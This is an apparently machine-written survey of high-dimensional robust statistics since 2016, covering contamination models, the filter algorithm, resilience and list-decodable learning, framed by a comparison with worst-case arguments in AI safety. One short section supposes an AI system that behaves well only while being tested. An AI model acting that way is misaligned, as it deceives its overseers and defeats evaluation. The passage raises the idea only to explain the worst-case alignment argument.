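# High-dimensional robust statistics since 2016 and the AI safety researchers who worked on it

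## Corrupted data and the problem left open until 2016

Robust statistics deals with data that are partly wrong. Its standard task is to estimate a property of a population, such as an average, from a sample in which an unknown minority of the entries are mistaken, faked or drawn from another population. The subject dates from about 1960, and good methods have existed almost from the start for data in which each item is a single number. When each item contained hundreds or thousands of numbers, statisticians had accurate methods and fast methods, but none that was both until 2016, when two groups of theoretical computer scientists independently found the first ones. Some of the people who extended that work, especially Jacob Steinhardt, were also working on AI safety, where worst-case arguments appear to have been less well received.

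### Means, covariances and dimension

Suppose a clinic records d measurements for each of n patients. Each patient is a point with d coordinates, and d is the dimension of the data. The sample mean is the average of the n points, coordinate by coordinate. The covariance is a d-by-d table that gives the variance of each coordinate and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. It determines how widely the data spread along any direction, including directions that combine many coordinates.

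Theorists usually begin with the easiest case. The uncorrupted points come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in d dimensions) with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and only its centre is unknown. The error of an estimate is its straight-line distance from that centre. With n uncorrupted points and no corrupted ones, the sample mean has an error of about √(d/n), and no estimator does better (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). A million points in 10,000 dimensions give an error of about 0.1.

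A single bad point can ruin the sample mean, because moving one of the n points by a distance t moves the mean by t/n, and t can be arbitrarily large. Discarding points that lie implausibly far out removes crude errors, but it can miss subtler ones in high dimensions. Each coordinate of an uncorrupted point differs from the centre by about 1. The squares of those differences add up over d coordinates, so a typical uncorrupted point lies about √d from the centre, or 100 when d = 10,000. A bad point can also lie 100 units away, in which case its distance doesn't distinguish it from the uncorrupted points.

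### What the adversary may do

Theorists model errors in the data as the work of an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the points, called the corruption fraction. In the additive contamination model, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, the data come from a mixture (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the distribution of interest and N is any distribution the adversary chooses without seeing the sample. This adversary can add bad points but can't remove honest ones. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects n honest points drawn from X, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The statistician receives the resulting n points without being told which were replaced.

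An adversary who can delete honest points as well as add bad ones can shift an estimate further. For example, if the data are one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 and ε = 0.1, an adversary who can only add points will put them all far to the right, which shifts the median by about 0.14. An adversary who can also delete will first remove the leftmost tenth of the honest points and then add the bad points far to the right, which shifts the median by about 0.25. Deletion also complicates proofs, because the adversary chooses which honest points survive, so they can no longer be treated as a random sample.

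The adversary can represent accidental corruption as well as a deliberate attack. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two studies mixed together, where one of the subpopulations does not fit the model. Diakonikolas and Kane mention biological data sets, in which natural outliers are common, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. A method that withstands the strong adversary covers all of these cases without requiring a description of the outliers in advance.

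The appeal of a worst-case guarantee is that the bound holds for every adversary within a stated class, including one with unlimited computing power. An average-case guarantee covers only what typically happens when the errors follow a specified random process, such as a faulty instrument supplying a tenth of the readings with ten times the usual spread. It can be correct and still useless if the real errors arise in some other way.

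The theorems of robust statistics combine worst-case corruption with uncorrupted data drawn at random from a well-behaved distribution. Their bounds hold with high probability over those draws. Diakonikolas and Kane describe this as a semi-random model. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without any restriction on the uncorrupted points, an adversary could erase all information about their mean.

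Statisticians traditionally judged estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that lets an adversary push the estimate arbitrarily far. The sample mean has a breakdown point of effectively zero, because one corrupted point is enough. The median of one-dimensional data has a breakdown point of one half, and no sensible estimator can exceed that, since beyond one half the corrupted points are the majority. But the breakdown point only separates finite errors from infinite ones, and a finite error can still be enormous. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) instead measured the distance between the estimate and the truth in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, one of the two breakthroughs of that year.

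### From Tukey and Huber to the dilemma

In 1922 Ronald Fisher formulated the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For Gaussian data, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre is the sample mean. John Tukey challenged the conventional preference for this estimate in 1960 by showing that several estimators that had fallen out of favour did better than maximum likelihood when the data were close to, but not exactly, Gaussian. In *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021) credit Tukey's paper with launching the field of robust statistics.

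Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992), supplied much of the theory. He studied contaminated normal distributions and found estimators, intermediate between the mean and the median, that are the most robust in a precise sense as the sample grows. The comparison covers all estimators that shift with the data when every point moves by the same amount. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards it as the first work to give a general mathematical definition of an approximately valid model.

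The resulting practical advice for one-dimensional data is to use the median in place of the mean, and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) in place of the standard deviation. A computer can find both by sorting the numbers. Difficulties began when statisticians tried to extend the median to higher dimensions, where "the middle" has several reasonable meanings.

The simplest candidate is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately and is very fast to compute. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) lists learning each coordinate separately among the natural approaches that fail. Each coordinate can be wrong by an amount of order ε, and d errors of that size combine, by Pythagoras, into a total error of order ε√d. Another candidate is the geometric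 median, the point whose summed distance to all the data points is smallest. An algorithm can also find it quickly, because the problem is convex and has no false minima. But Lai and colleagues proved that a suitable corruption gives it an error of order ε√d as well.

Tukey proposed a better definition in the 1970s. Every flat cut through a point divides the space in two. The point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any such cut, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In effect, it has to be near the middle along every direction, not only along the d axes. For Gaussian data, the Tukey median's error is of order ε whatever the dimension. That is the best possible up to a constant factor, so high dimension does not in itself make accurate estimation impossible.

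The Tukey median is NP-hard to compute in general, which means that no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the size of the input) unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an equally accurate alternative, which estimates the centre along each of a finite net of directions and then looks for a point that agrees with all the estimates. But the number of directions needed is exponential in the dimension d, and for d = 10,000 even 2 to the power d has 3,011 digits. As of 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no moderate-sized data set with more than six dimensions for which anybody had computed the Tukey median.

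Covariance estimation had the same problem. The minimum volume ellipsoid, a high-dimensional counterpart of the interquartile range, is provably robust but hard to compute. Statisticians had faster approximations for it and for the Tukey median, but these got worse as the dimension grew. In a 1997 retrospective that Diakonikolas and colleagues quote, Huber complained that a practical method ought to handle a medium-sized regression problem, on "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so", and that this requirement seemed to rule out all the recent proposals.

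Some earlier methods were partial exceptions. Methods for robust principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which data vary most, could tolerate a constant fraction of errors, but only if the errors were scattered through the table so that no whole data point was bad. Others allowed whole bad points, but the share they could tolerate shrank as the underlying structure became more complex. In 2009 Klivans and co-authors, working on a classification problem, used a spectral test for outliers whose error grew only with the logarithm of the dimension. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is technically related to it. But for estimating the mean of a Gaussian, the fast algorithms known before 2016 could keep the total error small only if the fraction of corrupted data shrank as the dimension grew.

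### The dilemma in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose the sample is very large, ε = 0.1, and the honest data are Gaussian, centred at zero with variance 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates. The adversary only adds points, each with a large positive value in every coordinate.

In a single coordinate, the median m is the value with half of all the data below it. No bad point lies below m, so that half must come entirely from the honest points, which are nine tenths of the data. Therefore 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m. This gives Φ(m) of about 0.556 and m of about 0.14. For a single measurement, an error of about a seventh of a standard deviation is modest, and it doesn't grow however far out the bad points go.

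The error is 0.14 in each of the 10,000 coordinates, so the total error is 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. A Gaussian centred on the estimate would hardly overlap the real one. More data would not help, because the error of 0.14 per coordinate remains even with an infinite sample. The geometric median does slightly better, with an error of about 11. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington that use the same corruption fraction, the extra factor of √d can easily make an algorithm statistically useless when d is large. The Tukey median would have an error on the order of 0.1, but nobody can compute it in this many dimensions.

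The sample mean's error has no such bound. If every coordinate of every bad point equals R, the sample mean shifts by 0.1R in each coordinate and by 10R in total, and the adversary can make R arbitrarily large.

When R = 1, every bad point lies exactly 100 from the centre, which is where the honest points lie, and each of its coordinates is only one standard deviation above average. Discarding distant points therefore removes nothing, and the sample mean is off by 10. The coordinate-wise median is still off by 14, since the bad points remain above it in every coordinate. Against this attack, the median does worse than the mean, even though it has the best possible breakdown point and the mean has the worst. The bad points are detectable because they all err in the same direction, but checking distances or single coordinates will not reveal this.

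The open problem was to find a polynomial-time algorithm whose error does not grow with the dimension, even when a constant fraction of the data is bad. The hardness results did not rule this out. They rule out a fast algorithm for computing the Tukey median of every possible data set, but leave open whether fast algorithms exist for data with more structure, such as a data set in which nine tenths of the points came from a Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues present the 2016 algorithms as a way around worst-case hardness by going beyond worst-case analysis. The progress came from making assumptions about the good points while still letting the adversary choose the bad points freely.

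### Another argument about worst cases

AI safety researchers also disagree about worst cases. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A worst-case alignment argument is the claim that a safety method must work even if the system turns out as unfavourably as the available evidence allows, for example if it behaves well only while somebody is testing it. Several of the researchers who worked on both robust statistics and AI safety criticised such arguments, so the people involved do not divide neatly into two camps. The claim that worst-case work was welcomed in robust statistics but resisted in alignment therefore needs to be tested and, if true, explained.

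## Proofs for a corrupted minority: fast and accurate estimation

Both 2016 breakthroughs appeared at FOCS, an annual conference on the foundations of computer science. Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart wrote one paper, and Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala wrote the other. Their algorithms differ, but both rely on the fact that bad points cannot move the mean far without inflating the variance in some direction. A computer can quickly find the direction of greatest variance.

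### How a shifted mean shows up in the variance

Suppose the honest points have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, the sample is very large, and the adversary only adds points. The bad points make up a fraction ε of the data and shift the overall mean by a distance δ in some direction. The honest points average zero in that direction, so the bad points must average δ/ε to produce the shift.

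The variance of the combined data along that direction has three parts. The honest points contribute their own variance times 1 − ε, and the bad points contribute theirs times ε. The gap between the two groups' means contributes ε(1 − ε) times its square. Since the gap is δ/ε, this part equals (1 − ε)δ²/ε, or about δ²/ε when ε is small. The adversary chooses how widely the bad points spread, but their variance can't be negative, so it can't offset the gap's contribution. Lai and colleagues use the matrix form of this identity, which covers all directions at once.

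With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, the bad points lie 10 standard deviations out on average, and the gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 to the variance. The honest points contribute another 0.9, so the variance in that direction is at least 9.9 when it should be 1.

The variance also reveals the earlier attack in 10,000 dimensions, in which every coordinate of every bad point equals 1 and distance from the centre doesn't identify the bad points. In any single coordinate the variance is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so nothing looks wrong. Along the diagonal, which weights all coordinates equally, the bad points lie at 100 and the variance is about 901.

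The variance along a direction is a quadratic function of that direction, so linear algebra can find the direction of greatest variance without checking directions one by one. That direction is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue. One standard method multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix repeatedly. The vector's component along the top eigenvector grows fastest and soon dominates. Medians have no comparable algebra, which is roughly why the Tukey median is so much harder to find.

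Conversely, if no direction has variance above 1.1, the gap term is at most 0.2, so the mean of the bad points is at most 1.5 standard deviations from the honest mean in any direction. The bad points therefore shift the overall mean by at most 0.15, whether d is 2 or 10,000.

### The filter

The filter turns this into an algorithm. It needs an upper bound on ε and some knowledge of the honest points' variance, which here is 1 in every direction. Every point starts with the same weight.

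1. Discard any point that lies much further than √d from more than a small fraction of the others. With high probability no honest point does.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance and the variance along it.
4. If that variance is close enough to 1, stop and return the mean.
5. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction, which reduces each point to a single number.
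6. Remove the points that lie suspiciously far out, or reduce their weights, and go back to step 2.

Researchers have proposed many rules for step 6, as Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. A simple one multiplies each point's weight by 1 − τ/τ_max, where τ is the point's squared distance from the current mean along the chosen direction and τ_max is the largest τ in the data. Points near the mean along that direction keep nearly all their weight, and the farthest point loses all of it.

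In the example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, if all the bad points sit at 10 along the chosen direction, the current mean is 1 and τ is 81 for each bad point. For honest points τ averages 2, which is their variance of 1 plus the squared error of the current mean. The bad points lose all their weight, a tenth of the total, and the honest points lose 2/81 of theirs, or about 2.5%. One round reduces the error of the mean from 1 to about 0.025 and leaves a variance of about 0.97 along this direction.

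The bad points lose more weight in total because they supply most of the variance. Of the 9.9 in the example, they supply 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 and the honest points supply 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The algorithm removes weight in proportion to these contributions, so the bad points lose 4.5 units for each unit the honest points lose. An adversary can force many rounds by spreading the bad points over many directions. But if the bad points lose at least as much weight as the honest ones in every round, the honest points lose at most ε of the total weight, because the bad points had only ε to begin with. The algorithm stops after at most 2εn rounds, since each round eliminates at least one point completely and the total loss of 2ε allows for at most 2εn eliminations.

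With ε = 0.1, the bad points contribute more than half of the variance whenever the top eigenvalue exceeds about 2. If the algorithm stops at that threshold, the remaining bad points can still shift the mean by about 0.35. To do better, it has to act on smaller excess variance, where the proportional rule fails. When the top eigenvalue is 1.5, for example, the bad points average 2.6 standard deviations out, but the honest points are so much more numerous that they contribute nearly two thirds of the variance and would lose more weight.

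This can be avoided for Gaussian data, because very few points lie far from the centre. If the bad points all sit at 2.6, a cut at 2.5 removes every one of them and fewer than 1% of the honest points. If they are more spread out, some must lie further away, where honest points are even rarer. The original filter therefore looks for a threshold beyond which the data contain clearly more points than a Gaussian would, and deletes everything beyond it. Getting a more accurate answer this way requires knowing more about the honest data.

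When the filter stops, some bad points usually remain. The final eigenvalue shows only that they haven't moved the mean far, since that would have raised the variance. This argument is rigorous if the honest data satisfy a condition that Kamath calls stability. Every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the honest points must have a mean within about ε√log(1/ε) of the true one, and a variance within about ε log(1/ε) of 1 in every direction. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) A large enough Gaussian sample satisfies this with high probability.

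The condition has to cover every large subset because an adversary under strong contamination can delete honest points. Deleting the top tenth of a bell curve with variance 1 lowers its mean by 0.195 and its variance to 0.71. The adversary can then place the replacement points far enough below the mean to bring the variance back to 1. The mean has now fallen by about 0.39, and checking the variance would not reveal the shift. When ε is small, the most extreme ε fraction of a bell curve averages about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations from the centre, which is why the error has a logarithmic factor.

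For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and ε below some constant, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the error under strong contamination is of order ε√log(1/ε). This requires on the order of d/(ε² log(1/ε)) samples, or about 430,000 before constants when ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000. There is evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the logarithmic factor from the error.

### Two other routes to the same answer

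The same paper contains a second algorithm, which uses convex programming to find a weight for every point. The weights must sum to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − 2ε)N), where N is the number of points, so the algorithm can't concentrate the weight on a few points. The weighted variance around the true mean must also be close to 1 in every direction. By the variance argument, any weights that satisfy these conditions give an accurate weighted mean. The set of such weights is convex, meaning that a blend of two acceptable sets is also acceptable, and convex problems are usually tractable. But the conditions depend on the true mean, which is unknown.

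Diakonikolas and colleagues get round this with a separation oracle, a subroutine that takes a proposed set of weights and either accepts it or returns a linear inequality that rules it out. The inequality must never rule out the ideal weights, which are equal on the honest points and zero on the bad ones. The oracle centres the data on the proposal's weighted mean and finds the direction of greatest variance. If the variance there is too large, it returns an inequality requiring a smaller average squared distance along this direction. In the example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, equal weights on all points give an average squared distance of 9.9. The ideal weights give 2, even measured from the wrong centre, so they satisfy the inequality. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, uses these inequalities to shrink the region of candidates until the oracle accepts one.

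The filter is faster because it needs only approximate eigenvalue computations, but the convex program sometimes needs slightly fewer samples. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, practitioners have preferred iterative outlier removal.

Lai and colleagues start from the observation that an adversary can make the top eigenvector misleading by planting decoys. If 1% of the data lies along the first axis, half at +100 and half at −100, these decoys add 100 to the variance along that axis without moving the mean. The other bad points, a further 9% of the data, can shift the mean in a perpendicular direction while adding much less variance there. The top eigenvector then points along the first axis and gives no information about the shift. The filter handles this by removing the decoys and repeating, whereas Lai and colleagues divide the space.

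Their algorithm first limits the influence of distant points. For Gaussian data, it gives each point a weight that falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the coordinate-wise median. It then ranks d perpendicular directions by variance and splits them into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It takes the mean in the low-variance half and starts again in the high-variance half, until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For d = 10,000, this takes about 14 halvings.

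The mean stays accurate in the bottom half because the bad points can add only limited variance. After the first step, no influential point lies much further than √d from the centre, so they can add at most about εd to the variance summed over all directions. If they shifted the mean substantially within the bottom half, some direction there would have a large excess variance. Each of the d/2 directions in the top half would then have at least as much, and the total would exceed the εd limit. The excess in the bottom half is therefore at most of order ε. A shift of δ requires an excess of about δ²/ε, so the shift is also at most of order ε. The errors from the roughly log d halvings are each of order ε and perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras the total error is of order ε√log d.

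So the error of this algorithm grows with the dimension, but extremely slowly. For d = 10,000 the factor √log d is about 3, while the filter's factor √log(1/ε) is about 1.5 at ε = 0.1. But Lai and colleagues covered a much wider class of distributions in their first paper. They reported that their code took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, well beyond the size that Huber had asked for. They also used a loop very like the filter, but only to estimate the largest variance of the uncorrupted data. It cut off extreme points along the direction of greatest variance until that variance looked normal.

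### Resilience

The 2016 proofs were long and tailored to particular distributions. In *Resilience* (2017), Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant looked for one simple property of the honest data that would make robust estimation possible. A set of points is (σ, ε)-resilient around a centre μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has a mean within σ of μ, so deleting any small fraction of the data barely moves its mean.

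Suppose the data contain an honest set S of (1 − ε)n points that is resilient around μ. An estimator that ignores running time can search through all subsets of that size, find any resilient one, S′, and return its centre μ′. S′ may contain many bad points, but S and S′ each omit only εn points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n. The shared points are a large subset of both S and S′, so by resilience their mean lies within σ of both μ and μ′. Therefore μ and μ′ are at most 2σ apart.

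For 1,000 points and ε = 0.1, each set has 900 points and they share at least 800, so σ must bound how far the mean moves when one ninth of a set is deleted. Deleting the top ninth of a bell curve moves its mean by 0.21 standard deviations. Ignoring sampling error, the estimate is therefore within about 0.43 standard deviations of the truth in any number of dimensions. The search is infeasible, since there are about 10^140 subsets of 900 points to try.

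Resilience determines the statistical limit on an estimate's accuracy, up to a constant, which leaves the computational problem of finding a large resilient subset quickly. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that special cases of resilience were implicit in earlier work, including the Diakonikolas paper, but only alongside stronger conditions. Kamath treats stability as a later name for resilience, but stability also restricts the variance of every large subset, and the filter relies on that extra condition.

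Bounded variance implies resilience. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, a fraction ε of the points can average at most 1/√ε from the centre, so deleting them moves the mean by at most about √ε. Steinhardt and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a set is resilient to deleting half its points, at least half of the set has bounded variance, with no factor that depends on the dimension. This connects resilience to fast algorithms like the filter, which need bounded variance to work. Steinhardt and colleagues' own algorithm combines an eigenvector-type computation with a filtering step. When honest data have bounded variance and ε is at most 1/4, it achieves an error of order √ε in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and colleagues obtained a similar result concurrently.

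The table gives the main polynomial-time error rates without constant factors, so it is useful mainly for comparing how the rates change.

| Honest data | Source | Order of error | ε = 0.1, d = 10,000 | ε = 0.01, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | Diakonikolas and colleagues | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | Lai and colleagues | ε√log d | 0.30 | 0.030 |
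| Bounded fourth moments, variance 1 in every direction | Lai and colleagues | ε^(3/4) √log d | 0.54 | 0.096 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | Steinhardt and colleagues | √ε | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A bound on the fourth moments limits the average fourth power of a point's distance from the centre along any direction, so it restricts the tails more than a bound on the variance does. If only the variance is known to be bounded, no estimator can improve on an error of √ε by more than a constant factor. This is because an uncorrupted distribution with bounded variance can have a tenth of its points 3 standard deviations out on one side, and no procedure can tell these points from corrupted ones.

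Bounds on higher moments permit smaller errors in principle. If the kth moment is bounded, resilience gives an error of order ε^(1 − 1/k), which approaches ε as k grows. Achieving these errors is computationally difficult because linear algebra can find the direction of greatest variance, but finding the direction with the greatest fourth or sixth moment is hard in general. When Steinhardt and colleagues first published their paper, no efficient algorithm achieved an error of smaller order than √ε for any general class of distributions, even those with tails as thin as a Gaussian's.

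The sum-of-squares method later made some of these smaller errors achievable. It is a hierarchy of convex programs that searches for algebraic proofs of inequalities. The algorithm looks for a short proof that a moment bound holds in every direction, instead of checking each direction separately. Steinhardt and colleagues report that Pravesh Kothari and Steinhardt soon afterwards improved the error from √ε to ε^(1 − γ), for any γ above zero, for distributions that satisfy the Poincaré inequality.

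This works only if a short proof exists, and theorists are still working out which distributions have one. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) extends the guarantee to log-concave distributions, a large family that includes the Gaussian, the exponential and the uniform distribution on any convex body. With moments up to order m, the error in the estimated mean is at most of order mε^(1 − 1/m), measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction. Taking m proportional to log(1/ε) reduces the error to order ε log(1/ε), which is optimal for the family. However, the number of samples and the running time then become quasipolynomial, meaning they grow faster than any fixed power of the input size but much more slowly than an exponential.

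### Covariance, regression and other losses

A filter needs to know the variance of the honest data in a direction to tell when the variance there is too high. So far that variance has been known, but in practice it usually isn't. Both 2016 papers deal with this by treating covariance estimation as another mean estimation problem. If the honest data have mean zero, their covariance is the average of the matrices xxᵀ, whose entries are the products of pairs of coordinates of a point x. Each matrix has d² entries, so the algorithm can treat it as a point in d² dimensions and robustly estimate the mean of those points. If the honest data don't have mean zero, the algorithm can pair up the data points and use the differences, which do. Pairing roughly doubles the fraction of corrupted data, because one bad point corrupts its whole pair.

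The covariance of the new points depends on the unknown covariance of the original data. For Gaussians, Diakonikolas and colleagues use an exact formula that expresses fourth moments in terms of second moments. This lets them compute from a guess at the covariance how much the products should vary, and detect corruption when the actual variation differs. Their full algorithm learns a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance to within order ε log^(3/2)(1/ε) in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions assign to any event. Their first analysis needed about d³/ε² samples. A follow-up paper in 2017 reduced this to about d²/ε², which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

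Lai and colleagues estimate the covariance under weaker assumptions, but they measure the error on an absolute scale set by the largest variance in any direction, so the estimate can be badly wrong where the variance is small. If the data have variance 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an error of 1 is minor in the first but 100 times the true value in the second. Closeness in total variation distance rules out such errors because it requires the estimate to be accurate in proportion to the variance in each direction.

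The original techniques also handle data that aren't Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues applied them to lists of independent yes-or-no variables, for which the error is of order √(ε log(1/ε)), or ε√log(1/ε) if no variable is close to certain. For mixtures of two such distributions, the error is much larger, of order ε^(1/6). For mixtures of a fixed number of spherical Gaussians, it is of order √ε up to logarithmic factors. Steinhardt and colleagues used a variant of resilience to find the few directions that capture most of the variation in a data set, even when up to a third of the points are arbitrary.

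Regression and most of machine learning fit a model by minimising a loss, which is a measure of error averaged over the data. Each data point has a gradient, a vector that indicates how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that point. Ordinary training repeatedly averages these gradients and updates the parameters, so a few bad points can distort the model just as they distort a sample mean. One remedy is to replace the average with a robust mean at every step. Another is to train normally, run the filter once on the gradients, discard the points it rejects and train again.

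In linear regression, a point's gradient is proportional to its prediction error times its vector of measurements, so a bad point is influential only if that product is large. The guarantees for mean estimation carry over when the honest points' gradients have bounded variance. If the loss is also convex, parameters at which the robust average gradient is close to zero are close to the best ones. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the same argument shows only that no small change to the trained parameters would noticeably reduce the loss on the honest data.

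Polynomial-time algorithms for regression under strong contamination began to appear around 2018. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes what was known when the measurements are Gaussian with unknown covariance and the outcome has random noise with standard deviation σ. An exponential-time method reaches the optimal error of order σε with about d/ε² samples. A polynomial-time method from 2019 comes close, with error of order σε log(1/ε), but needs about d²/ε² samples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion samples instead of a million. Even in this basic setting, nobody yet knows the best combination of sample size, robustness and accuracy that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve.

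### Faster algorithms and unknown corruption

The filter runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. One round takes time roughly proportional to Nd, the size of the data set, but deals with only one direction. An adversary can spread the bad points over many perpendicular directions, so the number of rounds may grow with d. The robust algorithms known before 2018 took time of order Nd² or more when ε was a constant. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) reduced this to Nd, up to logarithmic factors and a power of 1/ε. Reading the data already takes time Nd, so little further improvement in d is possible.

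Their algorithm starts with a guess at the mean and solves a convex program to find the weights that minimize the greatest variance around that guess. If this minimum is small, the weighted mean is accurate. If it is large, the program's dual solution, which proves that no weights can do better, gives a direction from the guess towards the true mean, and the algorithm moves the guess that way. Each move reduces the error by a constant factor, so few moves are needed. Cheng and colleagues used the structure of the programs to solve each one approximately in nearly linear time.

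Other researchers produced fast versions for covariance estimation and regression, as well as streaming algorithms, which read the data without storing all of it. *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) treats the case where only a few coordinates of the mean differ from zero. A covariance matrix has d² entries, so writing it out takes at least d² steps, and avoiding this matters when d is very large. Work on simpler methods also continues. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) studies choosing the weights as an optimisation problem to be solved by mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent suited to weights that must stay positive and sum to 1.

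Some statisticians think the adversary in these models is too strong. If ε stays fixed, the error never falls to zero, however much data is collected. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls even Huber's additive model "quite pessimistic" for this reason. Natural restrictions on the bad points would allow better estimates, but the review finds that little is known about how to exploit them in high dimensions. The complaint is fair when errors are accidental and have a recognisable form, but weaker when someone is deliberately tampering with the data, since an attacker won't respect the restrictions.

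The algorithms also take ε as an input, which users rarely know. This matters little for a single estimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues run the algorithm for a range of possible values and choose among the answers by comparing them with the data. It is harder to say how far the estimate might be from the truth. A data set that looks exactly Gaussian might be an untouched sample, or one in which the adversary has replaced a tenth of the points and moved the centre by 0.25. No one can tell from the data which it is, yet the two cases call for very different margins of error.

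*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of this problem. A confidence set is a region that contains the true value with a stated probability. Here it must be valid without knowledge of ε and as small as possible when ε is low. Not knowing ε forces the region to be larger, and the paper links this extra size to the computational difficulty of constructing such regions.

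## Proofs for a corrupted majority: lists of answers and a little trusted data

The filter and its relatives need most of the data to be honest. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what an algorithm can still learn when most of the data are not. They presented the paper in 2017 at STOC, another annual computing theory conference. In their setting, a fraction α of the points are honest, meaning they come from the distribution of interest. An adversary inspects these points and then chooses all the others, but can't delete any honest ones.

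### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose that α = 0.1 and the honest points form a Gaussian cluster. The adversary controls the other nine tenths of the data, enough to build nine decoy clusters with the same size and shape as the honest one, all far apart. Nothing in the data distinguishes the honest cluster from the decoys. If its position among the ten is random, a method that returns one centre has a 10% chance of being right, and a method that returns five has a 50% chance of including the right one. Only a list of about ten answers is sure to include it, however much data or computing power is available. When α = 0.5, a single decoy is enough to limit a method that returns one answer to a 50% chance of being right.

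The list doesn't have to be much longer than ten, because an answer is credible only if at least a tenth of the data supports it. A reasonable goal is therefore to return a short list that is guaranteed to contain at least one accurate answer. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced this idea, called list-decodable learning, in 2008. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that receives a badly garbled message can return a short list of possible originals. According to Charikar and colleagues, the 2008 results tolerated only a small share of adversarial data and gave lists too long to be useful in high dimensions.

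Charikar and colleagues give a simple argument that short, accurate lists exist, which anticipates the resilience argument they published a year later. A group of points is stable if it makes up at least a fraction α of the data, and every subset of it that makes up at least α²/2 of the data has nearly the same mean as the whole group. They pick stable groups one at a time, accepting a new group only if its overlap with each group already on the list is at most α²/2 of the data. When α = 0.1, each group has at least 10% of the data and any two overlap in at most 0.5%, so the list can hold at most 16 groups.

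Once no more groups qualify, the honest group must share more than 0.5% of the data with some group on the list, since otherwise it would qualify too. The two groups then have similar means, by the same reasoning as for resilience. For Gaussian data, the most extreme twentieth of a bell curve averages 2.06 standard deviations from the centre. So, ignoring sampling error, one of the 16 or fewer means is within about 4.1 standard deviations of the truth in any number of dimensions. But the search for stable groups is again infeasible.

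### One parameter for every data point

The fast algorithm applies to any problem in which each data point i supplies a convex loss function fᵢ. For estimating a mean, fᵢ(w) can be half the squared distance between w and the data point. Instead of fitting a single w to all the data, Charikar and colleagues give every data point its own parameter wᵢ and minimise

Σ cᵢ fᵢ(wᵢ) + λ tr(Y), with every wᵢ inside the ellipse defined by the matrix Y.

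The weights cᵢ all start at 1. The trace tr(Y) is the sum of the squared lengths of the ellipse's semi-axes, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises a large ellipse. Without this penalty, each parameter would equal its own data point. The penalty lets bad points affect the honest points' parameters, but only by changing the shape of the ellipse.

The penalty favours clusters because all the points in a cluster can share one long axis. Suppose the data form ten equal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, each with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres lie 100 units from the origin in perpendicular directions. An ellipse that reaches all ten centres needs ten semi-axes of length 100, so its trace is 10 × 100², or 100,000. Each point also lies about 100 units from its cluster's centre, so an ellipse that reached every point would need semi-axes of about 100 in all 10,000 directions,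 and its trace would be about 100 million.

With the λ that the algorithm prescribes, moving the parameters to the cluster centres adds about 900 per data point to the penalty and reduces the loss by 5,000. Also fitting the scatter around the centres would reduce the loss by another 5,000 but add about 900,000 to the penalty. The parameters for each cluster therefore bunch together near its centre. They end up about 85 units from the origin rather than 100, because the penalty pulls them towards it.

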